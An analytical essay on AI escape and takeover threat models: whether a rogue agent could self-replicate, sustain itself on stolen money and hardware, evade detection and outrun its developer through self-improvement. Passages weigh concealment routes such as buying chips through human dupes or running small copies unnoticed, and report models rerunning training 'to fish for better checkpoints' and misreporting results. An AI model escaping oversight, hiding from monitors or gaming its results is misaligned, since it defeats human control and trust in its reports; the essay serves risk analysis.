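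None of the models that copied themselves was a frontier model. The largest had weights of about 119 GB and ran on two H100s. Air and colleagues say a rogue frontier system would face extra barriers, since it would have to take its weights with it or recreate them, and might need specialised equipment to run. They add that these barriers could fall, for instance if the system used distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. The 81% for Opus 4.6 comes from a strong model installing a weaker one, so whatever spread from there would be less capable than the agent that started it.

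### Could stolen money and machines keep it going?

Some sceptics accept that an agent might break into computers but doubt that it could sustain itself afterwards. One version of the argument is based on power consumption. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If AI hardware is a thousand times less efficient, a human-level system needs 20 kilowatts, and if a superhuman system needs a thousand times as much again, it needs 20 megawatts. No home computer draws even 20 kilowatts, and home internet connections are too slow to pool many of them. The people hunting the system could also afford far more compute than it could steal.

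The point about pooling is sound, as the 20 gaming computers showed, but the point about cost is weaker. At a German household price of 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs less than €7 an hour, which is less than a human worker costs. The 20-megawatt system would use about €58 million of electricity a year, on top of the cost of its chips. Spending that much would be very hard to hide, but large thefts have raised more.

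Both factors of a thousand are guesses, and the first looks too high if a model of the size discussed here can do human-level work. Three Jalapeño chips can hold its weights at 4 bits, and at 700 watts each they draw 2.1 kilowatts together.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He expects future systems to need much less compute, perhaps as little as one chip for the equivalent of a person. He also thinks a superintelligent system could earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks. Others who share his view expect cheaper chips and better algorithms to let the same budget do about a thousand times as much in ten years.

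With $100 million in stolen money, an agent could rent roughly 2,900 to 4,600 H100s for a year at the prices above. That is enough for at least 350 servers, each holding the trillion-parameter model and serving many agents at once. So the strong form of the sceptics' claim, that a thief could not keep a leading model running at all, seems wrong at 2026 prices. A weaker form still holds, that the agent could not catch up with the leading developers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, about 400 times the stolen sum.

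Cost trends seem to support Byrnes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If the hardware an agent needs shrank at the same pace, the thousandfold gain would take under three years instead of ten.

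The hardware an agent needs probably doesn't shrink quite as fast as the 13-fold figure suggests, because that figure measures prices and an agent on captured machines needs chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. The price drop from losing that premium doesn't free any memory. One reader of their article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may understate the resources the work requires. Another expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. The rate also varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

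Timing matters more to the claim than any of these corrections. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of capability falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Cost therefore falls fastest just after a level first appears, and the first agent to reach that level has to run before that drop. A year later a thief could run an equally capable agent on a fraction of the hardware, but so could everyone else, and that agent would no longer be the first.

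Byrnes has an answer to this. If the first dangerous system comes from a new method far more efficient than today's, it could be cheap to run from its first day, and price trends for existing models can't rule that out. That would be the kind of jump Gwern's story relies on, and the argument would then depend more on the jump than on the stolen computers.

### Small enough to spread

An agent can avoid the hardware problem by being small. Epoch AI calculated that a 32 GB gaming card, which cost under $2,500 in 2025, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The best open models within that limit matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag ranged from 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests to 12.4 months when people voted for the answer they preferred.

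On that last measure, small models were improving faster than the frontier, by 125 points a year against 80. But Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than a year. The 40-billion limit also assumes only 8,000 tokens of text. An agent on a longer job needs more cache, which leaves less memory for the weights. Ahmad Osman's prediction in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) also implies a longer lag. He expects a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, to fit on a 32 GB card by late 2027, about 18 months after he spoke, and considers that estimate conservative.

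These lags show how much capability an agent gives up by being easy to copy. The trillion-parameter model can run only on powerful AI servers, which are few and closely monitored. A model that fits on a gaming card can run on far more computers, but it is months behind the best systems, which the defenders can use. In hacking, even the best open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

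Newer small models overtake older large ones. In the Palisade experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, running on one chip, beat the 122-billion-parameter model from the previous generation. This trend makes a widespread nuisance more likely every year. It gives little support to the claim that the system would be smarter than everything opposing it, because the advances that improve a 27-billion-parameter model also improve larger ones.

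An agent might run a large model on a few good servers to plan, while small copies spread and do the simple work. This is probably the most sensible arrangement for it. Defenders would then have to find the large model's servers, and removing them would leave many weaker copies still running.

### Renting and borrowing

An agent with money can rent servers that have the right chips and fast links between them, instead of taking over other people's. But it then has an account and a payment history, and the cloud provider can see how much it uses and close the account. If the agent hijacks someone else's cloud account, it doesn't have to open its own, but the real customer gets the bill and may notice.

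The agent could also use a model hosted by someone else. Many companies sell access to models over the internet, so the agent's own software could run on a cheap server with no AI chips, even the hospital's booking server, and send every question to a data centre. This would solve the hardware problem, but the company could cut the agent off. If that company is the agent's own developer, the agent may not count as at large under the definition used for the claim.

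Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, reviewed the ways outsiders might notice an AI system operating beyond human control, drawing on 14 expert interviews. They consider traffic to the companies that run models the most reliable place to look, because a few cloud providers handle most frontier reasoning. Odd bills and unusual purchases of computing power are further clues. They rate the chance of spotting a system copying itself between machines as low from public information, but high if regulators can see providers' records. They consider round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace a poor clue because it is easy to mimic.

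These are expert judgements. Bollinger and colleagues published them in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and had no confirmed case to check them against. They also warn that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with much confidence.

An agent that buys its own chips leaves the fewest traces once they are running, since no provider handles its traffic or sends it a bill. But somebody has to take delivery of the equipment, plug it in and pay for the power, so the agent needs at least one human accomplice or dupe. Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders can see less of a system as it moves from the cloud to its own hardware. A copy on a gaming computer in someone's spare room might go unnoticed for a long time, but it would be running a model that was at the frontier six months to a year ago.

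## Turning more computing power into speed and intelligence

Suppose the agent ends up with a hundred times the hardware it started with. The third step in the argument is that the extra hardware makes it much faster and more intelligent. The agent can use the chips to run more copies of itself, to let each copy think longer about a problem, or to train a better model. Only training changes the weights, and it takes far more computing power than the other two.

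### More copies at the same speed

Two servers running the same model do twice the work of one, but neither generates tokens any faster. A model produces one token at a time and each token depends on those before it, so a second machine can't start on later tokens until the first has produced the earlier ones. Splitting the model over more chips speeds up each token only until the chips spend more time exchanging results than calculating. On home internet connections that happens almost immediately, as happened with the 20 gaming computers.

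An AI agent needs better chips to think faster. In June 2026 OpenAI planned to offer its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 750 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*. At that speed, the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that Epoch AI equates with a day of human work would take between 18 minutes and three hours. They would take between 4 and 44 hours at 50 tokens a second, which is about what eight H100s could produce with the example model from the last section. An agent that captured a thousand more H100 servers would gain a thousand more workers at the slower speed. To think 15 times faster, it would need specialised machines like those from Cerebras, and even OpenAI expected to have few of them at first.

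Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much extra copies of an agent can speed up a job. If *n* copies can share a fraction *p* of the job and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes faster by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). If *p* is 80% for a hacking campaign, ten copies finish it 3.6 times as fast as one copy would, and a hundred finish it 4.8 times as fast. No number of copies can make it more than 5 times as fast, because the other 20% still takes the same amount of time.

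An agent can scan a million websites for a known flaw almost entirely in parallel, but much less of the work can be done in parallel when it is moving through one company's network. It has to see what the first machine connects to before it can choose the next, and it may have to wait until Monday for an administrator to log in.

Copies can also improve the odds of solving a single hard problem. If one copy has a 5% chance of finding an exploit in some program, 50 independent copies have a 92% chance that at least one of them will. Hacking suits this approach unusually well because the agent can test each attempt and discard the failures. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so their attempts aren't really independent, and even a million copies can't solve a problem that is beyond the model's ability.

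Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives an example of copies improving a model's results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 when it divided the work among subagents. The older GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0, so on this test dividing the work raised the score more than upgrading the model did. These scores are so close to the maximum that a better model has little room to improve on them, so the comparison may not hold for harder work.

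### Thinking for longer

The agent can let each copy reason longer before it acts, instead of running more copies. This improves performance without further training. OpenAI now reports GPT-5.6's results as curves that show how scores change with the amount of thinking.

Multiplying compute by a given factor seems to bring the same gain each time. By Gwern's rule of thumb, ten times the compute turns an even contest into odds of 3 to 1. If each further factor of ten triples the odds, a hundred times the compute gives 9 to 1 and a thousand times gives 27 to 1. That is a big advantage over one opponent that doesn't improve, but a single long chain of reasoning still takes time.

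A better model can do as well with much less thinking. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said that Fable 5 at low or medium effort often beat earlier models at very high effort. So an agent running an older model on many stolen chips might lose to a newer model that thinks only briefly, no matter how long the agent thinks.

### Training a better model

The returns to training are easiest to measure in effective compute, meaning the number of calculations the chips perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that in recent years a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement of about one GPT generation, like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount, each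 one adds a third of a generation, and each doubling adds a tenth.

Even a third of a generation would take a great deal of computing power. The estimates here assume that training the agent's present model took 10^27 operations and that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Both figures are round guesses. A run ten times as large, finished in 90 days, would need about 3.2 million H100s, nearly twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Repeating even the original run would take 17 to 27 years on the 2,900 to 4,600 H100s that $100 million a year would rent.

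Time is a problem as well as cost. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading AI model takes about three months. In the earlier model of the outbreak, defenders removed the agent from each machine after five days. At that rate, the agent would have to replace its whole cluster 18 times before training finished, and the chips would need fast links to one another throughout.

A larger training run also needs more data. By a common rule of thumb, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. A fugitive agent could copy public text, but developers also have their own practice tasks and records of how their researchers work. The agent could generate its own practice tasks, though this would take more compute.

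Additional training on an existing model takes much less computing power and is probably the best use of a modest amount of captured compute. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI agents on real model development, lists one such job at 20,864 H100-hours per run. An agent with 4,600 H100s could finish a run in under five hours. If the job made the agent a better hacker, it could raise the capture rate without making the agent much better at anything else.

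### Improving the software instead

An agent that can't get ten times the chips could look for a training method ten times as efficient. Finding one would advance it by the same third of a generation on the hardware it already has. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for further improvements. This feedback loop is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. In Gwern's story, a new training method likewise saves the escaped system.

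Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work put into the problem so far) doubles.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, the number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, and twice as many researchers finish it in 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

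The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years | Thousands of years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 25 days | 15 months |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for this value in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence allows anything from a stall to a thousandfold gain in little more than a year. They think there is about a 50% chance that the software loop could keep accelerating by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. They also estimate that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, a gain equivalent to roughly four GPT generations.

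At the central estimate, the explosion would look undramatic for some time. Each GPT generation requires a thousandfold gain, so the first would take 3.1 years, slightly longer than the time between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The second would take about a year and the third less than four months.

Fixed hardware lowers *r*, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for research. Doubling the researchers without adding chips then raises progress by a factor of only 1.46. Suppose *r* was 1.5 while labour and chips grew together. If labour alone grows, the effective value is 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.8, and the loop fades. (The estimate of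 1.2 already refers to thinking alone, so the same discount shouldn't apply to it twice.)

One of OpenRSI's experiments in training a small model from scratch takes 18,432 H100-hours per run, or 96 days on a server with eight H100s. A thousand copies of a highly intelligent AI agent sharing that server would spend most of their time waiting for the server.

### How good are the returns?

A sufficiently intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, and Yudkowsky thinks the returns on intelligence are high. His main evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans went to the Moon. He argues that if intelligence had sharply diminishing returns, the history of our ancestors should look different. He also points out that human researchers have so far made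 slow progress with brains that never improved, while an AI doing the research would get better at every step.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence about how quickly those effects appear. People had brains like ours for many thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, and they accumulated knowledge during that time. Other AI systems already have most of that knowledge too.

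*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the assumption that rapid growth would continue. Thorstad, a philosopher, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites a 1960 model that fitted the world's accelerating population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, whose modest edge over other people helped produce the computer. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

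Thorstad's leading example is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times the effort to keep up the pace. Yet the same history gives an *r* of around 5, because the transistor count doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while an 18-fold rise in effort is only about four doublings. Davidson and colleagues cite much the same figure for the improvement in computing power per dollar.

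Chip ideas got harder to find, but the returns to research were still far above 1. There was no explosion because people rather than chips did the designing, and the research effort doubled only about once a decade. So declining research productivity alone can't show that a self-improvement loop would fade.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is stronger. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly steady gains in performance. Explosive growth in efficiency could therefore produce much slower growth in intelligence, as the figure of 1,000 times per generation also implies.

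Thorstad asks for strong evidence because the hypothesis he rejects predicts that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first capable agent would need only a large enough lead to beat everyone else combined. A lead of one or two generations might be enough if nobody else advanced in the meantime.

### Shorter and shorter cycles

The times in the table can't keep shrinking forever, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out the consequences. Many models of self-improvement use the equation dA/dt = kA^*r*, where A is capability. (Ord's *r* is an exponent and differs from Forethought's *r*, but growth is exponential for both when *r* equals 1.) When Ord's *r* is above 1, capability in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects that literally, but it suggests extremely rapid growth shortly before that date.

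Ord objects that each cycle of the loop takes time, because a system has to build its successor before the successor can do any research. If the first cycle took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, an endless series of cycles would fit into 24 months. But if training and testing always take at least 3 months, only four cycles fit, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, this kind of runaway growth is impossible unless the cycle time falls rapidly towards zero.

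Growth can still be faster than exponential without running away. If the improvements keep getting larger, a fixed cycle of three months could produce extremely capable systems within a few years. Developers can also make some improvements in much less than three months by adding them to an existing model. Ord's result mainly counts against scenarios in which an agent goes from ordinary to unbeatable overnight. An agent running on a few thousand scattered chips would have unusually long cycles, because the same training run takes longer on less hardware.

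### How much AI research AI can do

An escaped agent would have to do its research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether current models can. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a better way of training a model that had already learned from text. It compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

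On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' reports were misleading as well. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." At a company, a colleague can check the work, but an escaped agent that did this would be choosing its next version by luck.

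Newer models did better, but the test no longer measured invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised, and it still didn't match the original result. A test of one invention on a budget of a few thousand dollars is too small to establish how good AI is at research in general. But it does show that leading models in 2026 struggled with invention, the step that the runaway scenario most depends on.

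AI does much better when it can measure what it is improving. Tom's Hardware reports that in an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That skill would be very useful to an agent short of chips, although the starting code may have been easier to improve than code that experts had already tuned.

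Anthropic's broader claims are harder to interpret. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity. Anthropic had also reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes this to mean that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which he considers very unlikely. By his equation, a fourfold gain in labour would more than double the pace of progress even without extra chips.

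METR was also sceptical of staff surveys. In May 2026 it judged that the survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence. It later ran a small experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two models on a task chosen in advance, so it can't show AI's total effect on research.

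The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the pace had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

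The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index covers work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

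Still, a real acceleration seems likely, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times.

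AI's share of the acceleration is disputed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's guess is about 80%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not cover the chips researchers use to try out ideas. If Tadepalli is right, an agent that copied Anthropic's models without its chips would get less than half of the acceleration.

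The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's equation, that would make progress nearly four times as fast, about double what METR found. Employees may be overestimating how much AI helps, or it may be helping mostly with work that wasn't limiting the company's progress.

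At both large companies, people still do much of the work. METR's interviewees said that research at Anthropic advances mainly through AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. An agent working alone would also have to do the work that people still do, which it can't yet, but might soon be able to at that rate of improvement.

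### Whether an escaped agent could outpace its developer

Suppose the remaining weaknesses disappear and a model can do all of AI research. One copy escapes and gathers 17,000 H100s, four to six times as many as $100 million would rent for a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about a hundred times as many as the escaped copy has. The escaped copy and the developer start with the same model, software and *r*.

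Suppose the developer's first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If research progress is proportional to hardware, an agent with a hundredth of the developer's hardware needs 50 years for its first doubling. That is probably an overestimate, since a hundred times the effort usually brings much less than a hundred times the progress. If progress rises only with the square root of hardware, the agent is ten times slower than the developer and needs five years.

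If the developer and the escaped agent have equal software, a high *r* favours whichever has more chips. The developer has more, so it finishes its first doubling sooner and compounds from there. A higher *r* makes its lead over the agent grow faster.

The agent does have some advantages. It has no customers to serve or safety reviews to pass, and it can work at any hour. It might also be lucky and find one brilliant idea that helps it more than having a hundred times the chips would, as in Yudkowsky's example of the simple trick. But the developer can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model looking for the same idea. If discoveries arrive at random in proportion to compute, the agent finds it first about 1% of the time.

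All of this assumes the developer is running the loop too. During METR's study, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and an escaped agent wouldn't take part in a slowdown. But a pause of a few months wouldn't let the agent catch up, because even on the gentler assumption its first doubling takes five years. A long halt that left existing chips easy to steal or rent would be more dangerous.

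Agents inside a developer avoid these hardware limits if they can influence the developer's research. Ord warns that self-improvement could let one misaligned AI deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Such an AI wouldn't have to capture chips or outpace anyone, because the developer would pay for the training runs and use the results.

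## How large capability jumps have been and how long leads last

An agent that cannot outgrow its developer might still win if it started far ahead of everyone else. That would require a training run to produce a model much better than any before it, and other developers to take a long time to match it. Years before anyone could measure this, people were arguing about whether it was likely.

### Many small improvements or a few big ones

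In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that broad ability comes from many separate tools, facts and methods, each of which helps a little. In his view, no project invents more than a small share of these and each gets the rest from other people by buying, copying or hiring, so a project that shares will usually overtake one that works alone. One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory built the first computer mouse. Engelbart wanted to make tools that would help his team make better tools, a loop that might have given the team a growing lead. The tools were good and spread around the world, but the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

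Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't change the brains of the people using them, so the improvements never fed back into the intelligence that produced them. He thought a few deep insights about how intelligence works could be worth more than any number of small ones. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. If so, the team that found the last missing insight might be the only one to have it.

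Modern AI partly supports both sides. One general recipe, training a large network on a lot of text, beat specialised, hand-built language systems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. As he expected, models with different designs still can't simply swap parts. But this has hardly slowed developers down, because they copy each other's methods. They read the same papers, hire each other's researchers and train their models on the output of better ones.

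Christiano argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that can do something extraordinary, he wrote, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly worse. That version would already be worth a lot of money, so developers would work hard to improve it and use up the easy gains before a sudden jump could happen. He also responded to the argument that AI could jump ahead as abruptly as humans did from chimpanzees. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once other changes happened to produce it, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every stage. Even Christiano's slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, would bring far faster growth than any on record.

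Christiano later gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-medal scores within days of each other, so the unexpectedly early result gave neither company a lead.

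Past technologies give a rough idea of how often large jumps happen. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, examined 37 technological trends and measured each sudden advance in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten advances that clearly represented more than a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The most striking example is the first nuclear weapons, which represented thousands of years of progress in energy per kilogram of explosive. They were not a large jump in energy per dollar, however, so the size of a jump depends on what is measured.

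AI Impacts looked for trends in which it suspected a jump, so its counts overstate how common jumps are, but they do show that jumps sometimes happen. Christiano's argument also allows for exceptions, such as a field where few people have been trying or a system that is nearly useless until its last part is in place.

### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's main measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's main measure of AI progress began rising 40% faster in October 2024.

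The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rate of growth remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.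 Epoch AI warns that the other three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning models are a good test of the old dispute because they are about as close as the field has come to a single insight that changed the pace of progress. That much supports Yudkowsky's side, but OpenAI did not have the insight to itself for long. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. On the index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model to reach the same score.

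### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest jump by a single model came in April 2026. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to let them fix their software first.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The central estimates differ by about four months of progress, but the intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview may have been level with GPT-5.5 or most of a year ahead of it.

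Measures of general ability are less conclusive. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% reliability. The estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 11 months of progress, which is too wide to show whether there was a jump.

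Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests, and found that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only one point above the same trend. The jump therefore seems to have been real, but it did not carry over to all of the company's models. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research, not to an AI improving itself.

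The jump was uneven in independent tests. The scores below come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

| What the test measures | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits from known browser flaws | 57% | 41% | 21% |
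| Solving hacking puzzles | 66% | 71% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80% | 78% | 42% |
| Fixing reported bugs in real software | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | 93% | 96% | 91% |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits. It was slightly behind on the puzzles, though the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. Looking at either result alone could mislead a reader about the gap between the two models.

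### Finding a flaw and using it

An attacker needs to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the two tasks take different skills. Finding a flaw might mean spotting a line of code, among a million, that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that turns that corruption into control of the machine. Most of the tests in the Cyber-ECI measure skill at exploiting flaws. In the browser test in the table, for instance, the model already has the flawed program and the fix.

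In June 2026 Epoch AI could find no public benchmark for discovering flaws on which better models could still score higher, so it looked at real reports of flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may reflect spending rather than ability, because spending also rose sharply at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them.

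Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

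A later comparison also suggests that a lead in finding vulnerabilities is hard to keep. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment by an Israeli company, A Security, which planted flaws in web applications built for the purpose. DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic model, and the AI agents began with a list of 100 leads to check, which is easier than starting from nothing. Still, an agent that can find flaws would probably not be the only one.

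### Why people disagreed about the jump

Some of the dispute about Mythos Preview arose because people tested different versions under the same name. Anthropic had an early version from partway through development and a much stronger one that it shared in April. Several published results came from the early version, so people who cited them to say that Mythos Preview was about equal to GPT-5.5 were right about that version.

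Saturated benchmarks caused further confusion. A benchmark is saturated when the best models are so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If two models both score 95% on a test in which 5% of the questions are faulty, one could be far better than the other without the scores showing it. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum on two established hacking benchmarks, so its lead became obvious only when researchers released harder ones.

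Tests can hide jumps when models already score near the maximum, but pass-or-fail tests can exaggerate them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts.

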